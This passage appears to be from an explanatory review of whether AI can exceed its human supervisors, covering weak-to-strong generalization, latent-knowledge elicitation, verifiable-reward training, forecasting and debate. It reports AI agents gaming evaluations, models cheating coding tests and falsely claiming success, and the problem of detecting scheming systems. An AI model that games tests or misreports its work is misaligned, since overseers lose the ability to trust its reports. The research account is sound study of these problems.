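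Some evidence from inside the models supports this. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. When the large model was first trained on its supervisor's faulty labels, the right distinction became easier to find, and the probes' accuracy rose to 78%. A large model fully trained on correct labels reached 82%.

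Larger students also agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Still, students generally agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method has no explicit model of those mistakes, but it assumes that the supervisor is probably wrong wherever a capable student confidently disagrees with it. This assumption is sensible when the supervisor is a tiny network, but less safe when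 the student has learned a popular misconception from human text, since the student may be just as confident about that.

### What the student must fail to fit

In 2024 Moses Charikar and colleagues introduced an inequality that shows how disagreement can turn into accuracy:

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

The *misfit* is how far the student's predictions are from the labels it trained on, and ε is a correction for disagreement that doesn't help. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20.

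For squared errors, the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Everything the student could learn can be pictured as a flat floor, with the truth at a point on the floor and the teacher at a point above it. A student that fits the labels as closely as it can ends up directly below the teacher, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth therefore equals the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the square of the teacher's height. The squared height is the misfit, so the student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the misfit, and ε is zero. However, the student keeps all of the teacher's error that lies along the floor.

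The student therefore has to be able to fit the truth without also fitting the teacher's mistakes. It may have no way to represent the mistakes, or it may be able to represent them but not learn them, because training stopped early or a penalty on complicated solutions prevented it.

A student does not become more accurate than its teacher just by disagreeing with it. A student that guessed at random would have a large misfit, but ε would be large too. With a misfit of 0.12 and an ε of 0.25, for example, the inequality only guarantees an error below 0.43, which is worse than the teacher's.

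Earlier proofs left ε mostly unexplained and assumed that the student could learn any blend of two functions it could learn separately. Neural networks that sort things into classes usually violate that assumption. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption and shows that ε equals the student's typical error multiplied by a measure of how far the student is from the average of all the teachers that could have led to it. The paper also proves that, in one kind of regression, a large enough student converges to this average.

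Averaging over possible teachers removes the quirks of the one that wrote the labels, such as errors caused by an unlucky sample of training data. The result therefore resembles a vote among many teachers, even though the student learns from only one. Like a vote, it doesn't correct mistakes the teachers share. Xu and colleagues also found that confident predictions help produce the effect, which is consistent with the success of rewarding confidence.

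### The student can also discard what was right

A student drops any part of the teacher's labels that it can't represent, and sometimes that part was correct. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The teacher's label is always 2u + z + v. The student can't use v, so it learns 2u + z.

| If the truth is | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
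|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Dropping v hurts the student in the first row, where the supervisor was right about it, and helps in the second, where the supervisor was wrong. The labels and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether the student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai prove that any procedure without correct labels will get this question wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with human behaviour, though here some correct labels would resolve it.

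The supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine whether the student outperforms it either. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ in whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

### Too much training, too many labels

On human ratings, when the gap between the models was large, the accuracy of Burns and colleagues' students often rose and then fell before they had gone through all the examples once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on ratings and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

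Mathematical models of the process show the same pattern. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, and in which the teacher errs only because it has too few neurons. The student picks up the strongest patterns in the labels early and the teacher's peculiarities later. If it trains forever, its error becomes equal to the teacher's. If it stops at the right time, its error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. (These results describe an approximation to the networks, which Oliveira and Paquette checked by simulation.)

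*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses students that learn more of the network. With plenty of data, such a student can reach almost no error on new examples while still disagreeing with a fair number of its training labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student matched every label, its error rose back to nearly the teacher's level. With too little data, the student may do badly because it memorizes irrelevant details.

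More labels can also do harm, which is unusual in machine learning. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that in a simple regression with no early stopping, the student beats the teacher only when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. Below that range the labels carry too little signal, and above it the student can reconstruct the teacher's noise. They cite a study of language models by Dan Busbridge and colleagues in which additional labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. More labels can still help when the student's size is the tighter limit.

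A company that collects human ratings normally assumes that more ratings and longer training will improve its reward model. This research suggests that past some point both would make the model reproduce the raters' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that the student should not train too long, and adds that a good supervisor matters.

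### Mistakes that are easy to learn

How much a student gains depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the labels contain. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. When they reversed labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn. Students trained with the labels of the longest questions reversed learned those errors much faster than they learned the errors of an ordinary weak model.

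In a more controlled test, they gave the supervisor a subset of the student's internal features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the errors instead came from reversing labels at random, with the same overall accuracy, the same student did substantially better than its labels.

People's mistakes are often closer to the longest-question case than to random reversals. For example, a reward model can easily fit a rater's preference for long answers, so the misfit inequality doesn't protect against it.

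*Spurious correlations* are another source of mistakes that are easy to learn. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model may partly rely on the background and misclassify a cow on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student can improve on such a teacher. In their model, this depends on the share of unusual pictures, such as cows on sand, in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels. If the two shares are the same, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the gain shrinks as the difference grows, and the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. For example, if 5% of the teacher's training photographs were unusual and it then labelled a collection in which half were, the student would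 be at risk of improving on the teacher only a little or not at all.

Systematic error does not always prevent the effect. In Liu and colleagues' theory, both models can learn the truth, and the teacher errs because it had a limited number of noisy examples. A belief shared by every doctor of a certain generation is a different kind of error. The experiments with deliberately patterned labels are better evidence about that kind, and their results are less encouraging.

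As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. They report consistent improvements across ten teacher-student pairs. Like the confidence reward, this method relies on the student being right when it is confident.

### Predicting the labeller instead of the truth

A very capable student might learn to reproduce the labeller's mistakes accurately, because training rewards it for predicting the labeller. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the cameras, anyone watching the screen will be fooled, but the AI may know that the diamond is gone. They ask how its developers could train it to say so.

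They could ask it questions about many simple situations in which people know the answer, and train it until its replies match those answers. At least two strategies would pass this training. A *direct translator* works out what is true and reports it. A *human simulator* works out what a person looking at the same evidence would say. Their replies differ only when people are fooled.

If the labels contain mistakes, the two strategies no longer fit them equally well. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get 500 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator disagrees with the 500 wrong ones. Training that minimizes disagreement therefore favours the simulator, and collecting ten times as many labels of the same quality makes its advantage ten times as large. This is the same point Christiano made about accuracy. For training to produce the translator,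 something other than fit, such as a preference for simple or fast strategies, would have to favour it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several such preferences and could imagine cases in which each would still select the simulator.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by adding the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, so that the student could easily copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence reward, it averaged under 5%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks. A student seems to copy its labeller when the labeller's verdicts are very easy to predict.

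Their ordinary experiments may therefore make the problem look easier than it is. A large language model has had little training in predicting a small one's errors, but it has learned from vast amounts of text how people reason and where they go wrong. Kulveit's objection to Yudkowsky, that copying the process behind a systematic error is often the easiest way to predict it, applies here too. Another reason to discount the good results is that the language tasks probably resembled material in the student's original training text, in which people had already given competent answers. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out. The image experiment is some evidence against this worry, since DINO had learned from pictures without any labels.

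### Doing without human labels

If human labels invite a model to simulate people, one option is to leave them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own examples by looking for the set of labels that made the most sense together. They call the method *internal coherence maximization*. It gives a set of labels D the score

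U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without I(D), marking every statement "true" would score very well.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor early guess, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

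This worked as well as training on the correct labels when the task was judging solutions to school mathematics problems or recognizing the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It clearly beat training on labels from human crowdworkers when the task was choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers.

In that last comparison, each training example had a label from one person, while the test answers came from a majority of four people. The method therefore matched a small group's answers better than training on individuals' labels did. Removing individuals' random errors would be enough to produce that result, so the result is not evidence that the method corrected a mistake most people share.

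Wen and colleagues also tried a task at which language models are already much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify which the man wrote. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could check the answers. Five human annotators reached 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, and prompting the model with the human labels did much worse. Here the model surpassed the people available to supervise it by using information it had already learned and that they lacked.

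At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled in this way. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, which may have blind spots of its own, so they show parity only by that model's standards.

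### Coherent labels can be about the wrong thing

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They supposed that someone likes poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. Language models don't treat mentioning the sun as part of what makes a poem good, so information about a preference peculiar to one person has to come from that person.

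It is more troubling when the model finds a coherent but wrong pattern. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind favour the labels with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model already expects. The statements that are true may be easy to describe in this way, but the statements that a conservative voter would accept, or that most people believe, may be too.

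*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of several methods for this problem. One test used LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. With a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, all but one method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another test, with a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was a different method each time, which gives little reason to trust either on a new task.

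Some of these methods also train on easy examples with correct labels, so a few reliable labels evidently don't solve the problem completely. Coherence methods avoid the labeller's errors by using no human labels, but they assume that truth is the most prominent pattern in the data. That assumption is often false on political questions, where people would most want an impartial judge.

### Letting AI agents look for better methods

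Researchers have also tried to automate the search for ways of learning from weak supervisors. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that can write and run code, proposed methods, tested them on small open models and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent a week on the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents had recovered 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of around $18,000.

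The gains carried over only partly to new tasks, where the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, such as running the code in question to see whether it worked instead of learning from the weak supervisor.

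A method that succeeds on one pair of models may be exploiting peculiarities of that pair, and 800 hours of trial and error gave the agents many chances to find them. The agents also depended on a server that scored each attempt against the correct labels, which nobody would have for a question that people can't answer.

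## Reasoning trained on answers that can be checked

For some questions, correct labels are easy to get because a program can mark answers right or wrong without relying on human opinion. It can compare the solution of an equation with an answer key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Developers of reasoning models use these *checkable* tasks in a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

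### How the loop works

The model has already learned to predict human text. Given a problem, it writes several chains of reasoning, often eight, each ending in an answer. The checker gives a reward of 1 to an answer that is exactly right and 0 to any other. Training then makes the successful chains more probable and the failed ones less probable, and the changed model tries the next problems. The aim is to raise

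J = average of r(x, y) over problems x and the model's own answers y

where r is the checker's mark. Human answers don't appear in the formula.

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) describes the most common version, in which the program compares each chain's reward with the average for the same problem. If two of the eight chains are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right chains score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the program has no difference to learn from.

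In the earlier example, 55% of people share a misconception, so low-temperature sampling always gives the wrong answer. If a model that starts out right 45% of the time trains with a checker instead, it gets between three and four of every eight attempts right on average. The checker rewards those attempts, and the share of right answers climbs towards 100%. This can work even when the misconception is much more common. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, about a third of the groups of eight would still contain a success to learn from.

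For his argument, Christiano assumed that the data are human behaviour and that the learner's target is that behaviour. Neither premise holds here, because the model writes the data and the checker sets the target. Human text still determines which ideas the model tries first, but the checker determines which behaviour is discarded. In the case of the doctor who prescribes the worse drug out of habit, records of which patients recovered could expose the mistake.

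The method still depends on the checker being right and checking what matters. People write the answer keys and tests, and they sometimes make mistakes. A checker that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. A model can also learn to pass the test without doing the task, because successful cheating earns the same reward as solving the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The rates on ordinary tasks are presumably much lower.

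### AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go was an early demonstration of how much a system can gain by dropping human examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. It used search to find better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network to predict those moves and the game's winner, as determined by the rules of Go.

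*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver and colleagues, reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network of the same design only on human games. It predicted human experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Christiano's argument would lead one to expect this result.

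Go is unusually suitable for this because the rules determine the winner of every game automatically, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength. Mathematics has formal proof systems, which similarly let a computer check each step of a proof.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from such cases in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. They argue that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs.

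They therefore want a source of data that improves as the system does. They call it *experience*, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

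Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn over long streams of experience, to act on the world directly instead of only through conversation, and to find ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought. Their claim about rewards is the most relevant to human error. Developers usually reward a language model using what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance, because the agent can't discover a better strategy if the expert doesn't recognize that it's better. The alternative is a *grounded* reward, which comes from the action's consequences.

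People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting what they experience. Someone who eats a cake and says whether it tasted good is part of the environment, whereas an expert who grades the recipe after reading it is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton also mention reports of tiredness after exercise and of headache pain.

Human judgment does limit the AI trained on it, but the backflip experiment showed that this limit can be well above what people can do themselves. Grounded rewards don't remove every human error either. Someone can reliably say that a cake is tasty and still regret eating it every day. Somebody has to choose which consequences count, which is a normative assumption. *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that Silver and Sutton leave open how to make such agents do what people want.

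### Does the training add ability?

A language model starts from human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. Training can only reinforce chains of reasoning that the model already writes at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what the *base model* (the model before this training) could already do.

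They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

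| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Each base model could also solve almost all the problems that its trained version could.

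One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model that learned from a stronger model's written reasoning could solve problems that its base model could not.

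If these results hold generally, the training mostly selects from reasoning that the model had already learned, largely from people. That selection is still very useful to someone who can't tell which answers are right, because the trained model gives the right answer first, while the base model might give it only once in 128 attempts.

### The replies

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's approaches less varied, which lowers its chances on other problems. On two difficult tests, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised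 first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A falling total can therefore hide gains. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Luck could account for some of the gains. A problem that the base model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so solving it in a later test could look like a new ability.

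Their other experiment gets around part of this difficulty. They trained a model only on problems that it had just failed all eight times. It had no correct answers to learn from, but their version of the method counts a wrong answer as −1, so training made the failed approaches less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is three problems, and on the other three tests the refined version stayed within half a point of the base model. All the models had about 7 billion parameters.

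*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the losses on problems that the base model rarely solves. The model can settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the right one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, for instance, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time.

Small tests can make the evidence for either side look stronger than it is. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, describes as decisive its evidence that training does not expand ability. But the drop in pass@64 it reports, from 0.667 to 0.633, is a difference of one problem out of 30.

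Better evidence of new ability comes from puzzles that the base model never solves. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed every maze of five or more steps, even with 512 attempts. After training, it could handle mazes of about six steps, up from two, and it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, which the base model had consistently failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles that a small model never fully solved in 128 attempts. After training in stages on 742 examples, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. These are narrow, artificial tasks, but the results are hard to explain as better selection from answers the model already gave.

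*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can search for information between steps of reasoning. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

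In the same experiment, another copy of the base model was trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. The model trained by trial and error missed only one of those 73 and solved nine others.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now regularly solve a problem it almost never solved before. Whether training appears to add an ability or surface an existing one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A survey, *Reward Modeling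 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved but suggests that new behaviour may appear near the limit of what a model can do.

Even if the base model sets a limit, that limit can be higher than any one person's, because a checker can pick out combinations of different people's ideas that nobody had tried. Mathematics now provides examples. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay on forecasting in the newsletter Telling the Future, says its writer doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge until they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Human text can't contain the solution to an open problem, so on some problems a system that began by imitating people has done better than any of them. These systems have had several kinds of training, so the results don't show how much the checker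 contributed.

### Forecasting, where the answer arrives later

Forecasting requires judgment about politics, business and science, and experts often disagree. But a forecast about next month can be checked when the month is over.

A common way to mark forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

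(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Suppose people usually give a 30% chance to a type of event that happens 10% of the time. A model that imitates them will score 0.04 worse per question on average than one that forecasts 10%. Training on the outcomes would push the model towards 10%, which averaging people's forecasts could not do. But one outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, so this training takes many questions. Questions that depend on the same recession or election also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

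Developers can test a system without waiting for events by giving it a snapshot of the information available at some past date, asking it what happened next, and comparing the forecast with the known result. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, start-ups then change the instructions or the data and run the same questions again, which no person could do without remembering the answers. In part of this learning, developers adjust the program around the model rather than the model itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that this program leads an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process.

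The standard of comparison is the *superforecaster*, someone with an exceptional forecasting record. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In February 2026, Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, but projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test.

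On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

Telling the Future points out that parity in the July result means the difference was too small to detect. Its writer, who works with one of the start-ups, also compares tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think success in them proves that AI systems are as good as the best people. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* repeats a developer's claim to have turned $35 into $1.9 million on a prediction market. One such success is weak evidence, because developers who lose money are less likely to make the news.

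It is also unclear which human errors these systems avoid. The Telling the Future essay says that AI judgment is generally still worse than human judgment, and credits the results mainly to how much work a system can do. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take the writer a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. People without that time have to take shortcuts, so much of the gain could come from more thorough research, even if training on outcomes corrected no mistake that people share.

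### Tasks that nobody can mark

People most want help with questions that have no answer key and no date by which the answer will be known. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, which don't. Proving a theorem is crisp, while recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer right. People still recognize buses reliably, so they can supervise a machine that does it. A *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy task is one on which human judgment is also systematically flawed. The history of science has many examples. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

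Their main concern is a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more capable AI systems safe. Somebody has to estimate, at the end of that research, the probability that the next system is *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it proves.

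They also have to combine many pieces of evidence, and the overall assessment could be badly wrong even if each piece is sound. Suppose the odds that a system is scheming start out even, and each of ten studies halves them. If the studies are independent, the remaining probability is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave the probability at 33%.

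Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes could be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will be unlike any that a person would make. For example, a research agent might give a file a name that reveals the purpose of a test to the system being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check for that. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and reviewers will have more work to check. Some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

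Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in safety research a mistake might not become clear until a dangerous system has been released. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to do these tasks well the first time, even though human feedback can't reliably teach them how.

The opposing view is that a model trained on a wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve at tasks that can't be checked. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for this view. Working through a hard proof, for example, takes patience with detail and a willingness to drop bad ideas, and both seem useful in almost any kind of research.

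Researchers have measured some transfer, mostly between similar tasks. When Chen and colleagues used the most common method to train a model on one collection of mathematics problems, its first-attempt success on a separate set of olympiad problems rose from 28.5% to 39.6%. They attribute part of such gains to the model learning to present answers in the form the checker requires. Zhai and colleagues found no net transfer from search questions to mathematics. Their model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after training, with three newly solved and three no longer solved. The training used only 200 questions, so it is a poor test of what very broad training might do.

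Forecasting is a more encouraging case. General models, which weren't built mainly to forecast, are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But skill at one kind of forecast did not fully carry over to another. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts who spoke to the writer expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because only one of the two possible election results happens.

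Each of these measurements depended on being able to mark both the first task and the second. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is a problem in principle. Suppose developers want an agent that can design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may still become very good at predicting their results. To find out whether its skill carried over to designing experiments, people would have to judge those experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues also discount the good results on fuzzy tasks such as writing, because people can judge writing well enough to train a model on it directly.

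The argument doesn't show that transfer will fail. If broad training kept improving performance on tasks that researchers had held out and graded only afterwards, we would have reason to expect improvement on other tasks too. That reason would be weaker for tasks people systematically get wrong, because researchers can only test on tasks that somebody can grade.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise training on tasks that only experts can mark, then having experts check the result. Completed research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data could serve the same purpose. For the tasks that remain, they see two options. One is to predict the outcome, without measuring it, from a theory of how training generalizes, but nobody has a good enough theory yet. The other is to make people better judges of the target task, perhaps by breaking it into parts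 they can check, though Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of the parts too.

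## Debate before a human judge

A person may be able to judge a question that is too hard for them if somebody narrows it down to one small point they can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI models do this narrowing by arguing opposite sides, and a weaker judge decides who wins.

### How a debate works

Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true, useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the weakest step in the other's argument. A model that criticizes its own draft has no opponent that gains by finding what it missed. After enough training of this kind, developers can use a model's answers without running a debate each time.

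Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first model objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate now depends on how long the express service takes, and the person can look that up without weighing everything else about the two places.

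A debate follows one line of argument through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both models are strong, the line they choose is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves of two Go professionals can still get a good idea of which one is better by watching them play one game.

### What a limited judge could settle in principle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's reach. They replaced the person with a program that works in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy in that sense. A single adviser who supplies evidence extends the judge's reach to the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions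 are quick to check. If H(q, x) is the judge's verdict on question q after seeing evidence x, the adviser succeeds when

there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

In a debate, an opponent can answer with a statement y, so the first debater succeeds only when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

The first debater now needs evidence that holds up against every possible reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists widely believe that it is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

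Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Alice, the first debater, says how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime, so checking her figure directly would take about a million tests. Instead, Alice must give figures for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. If all of Alice's figures are correct, Bob has no false one to point to.

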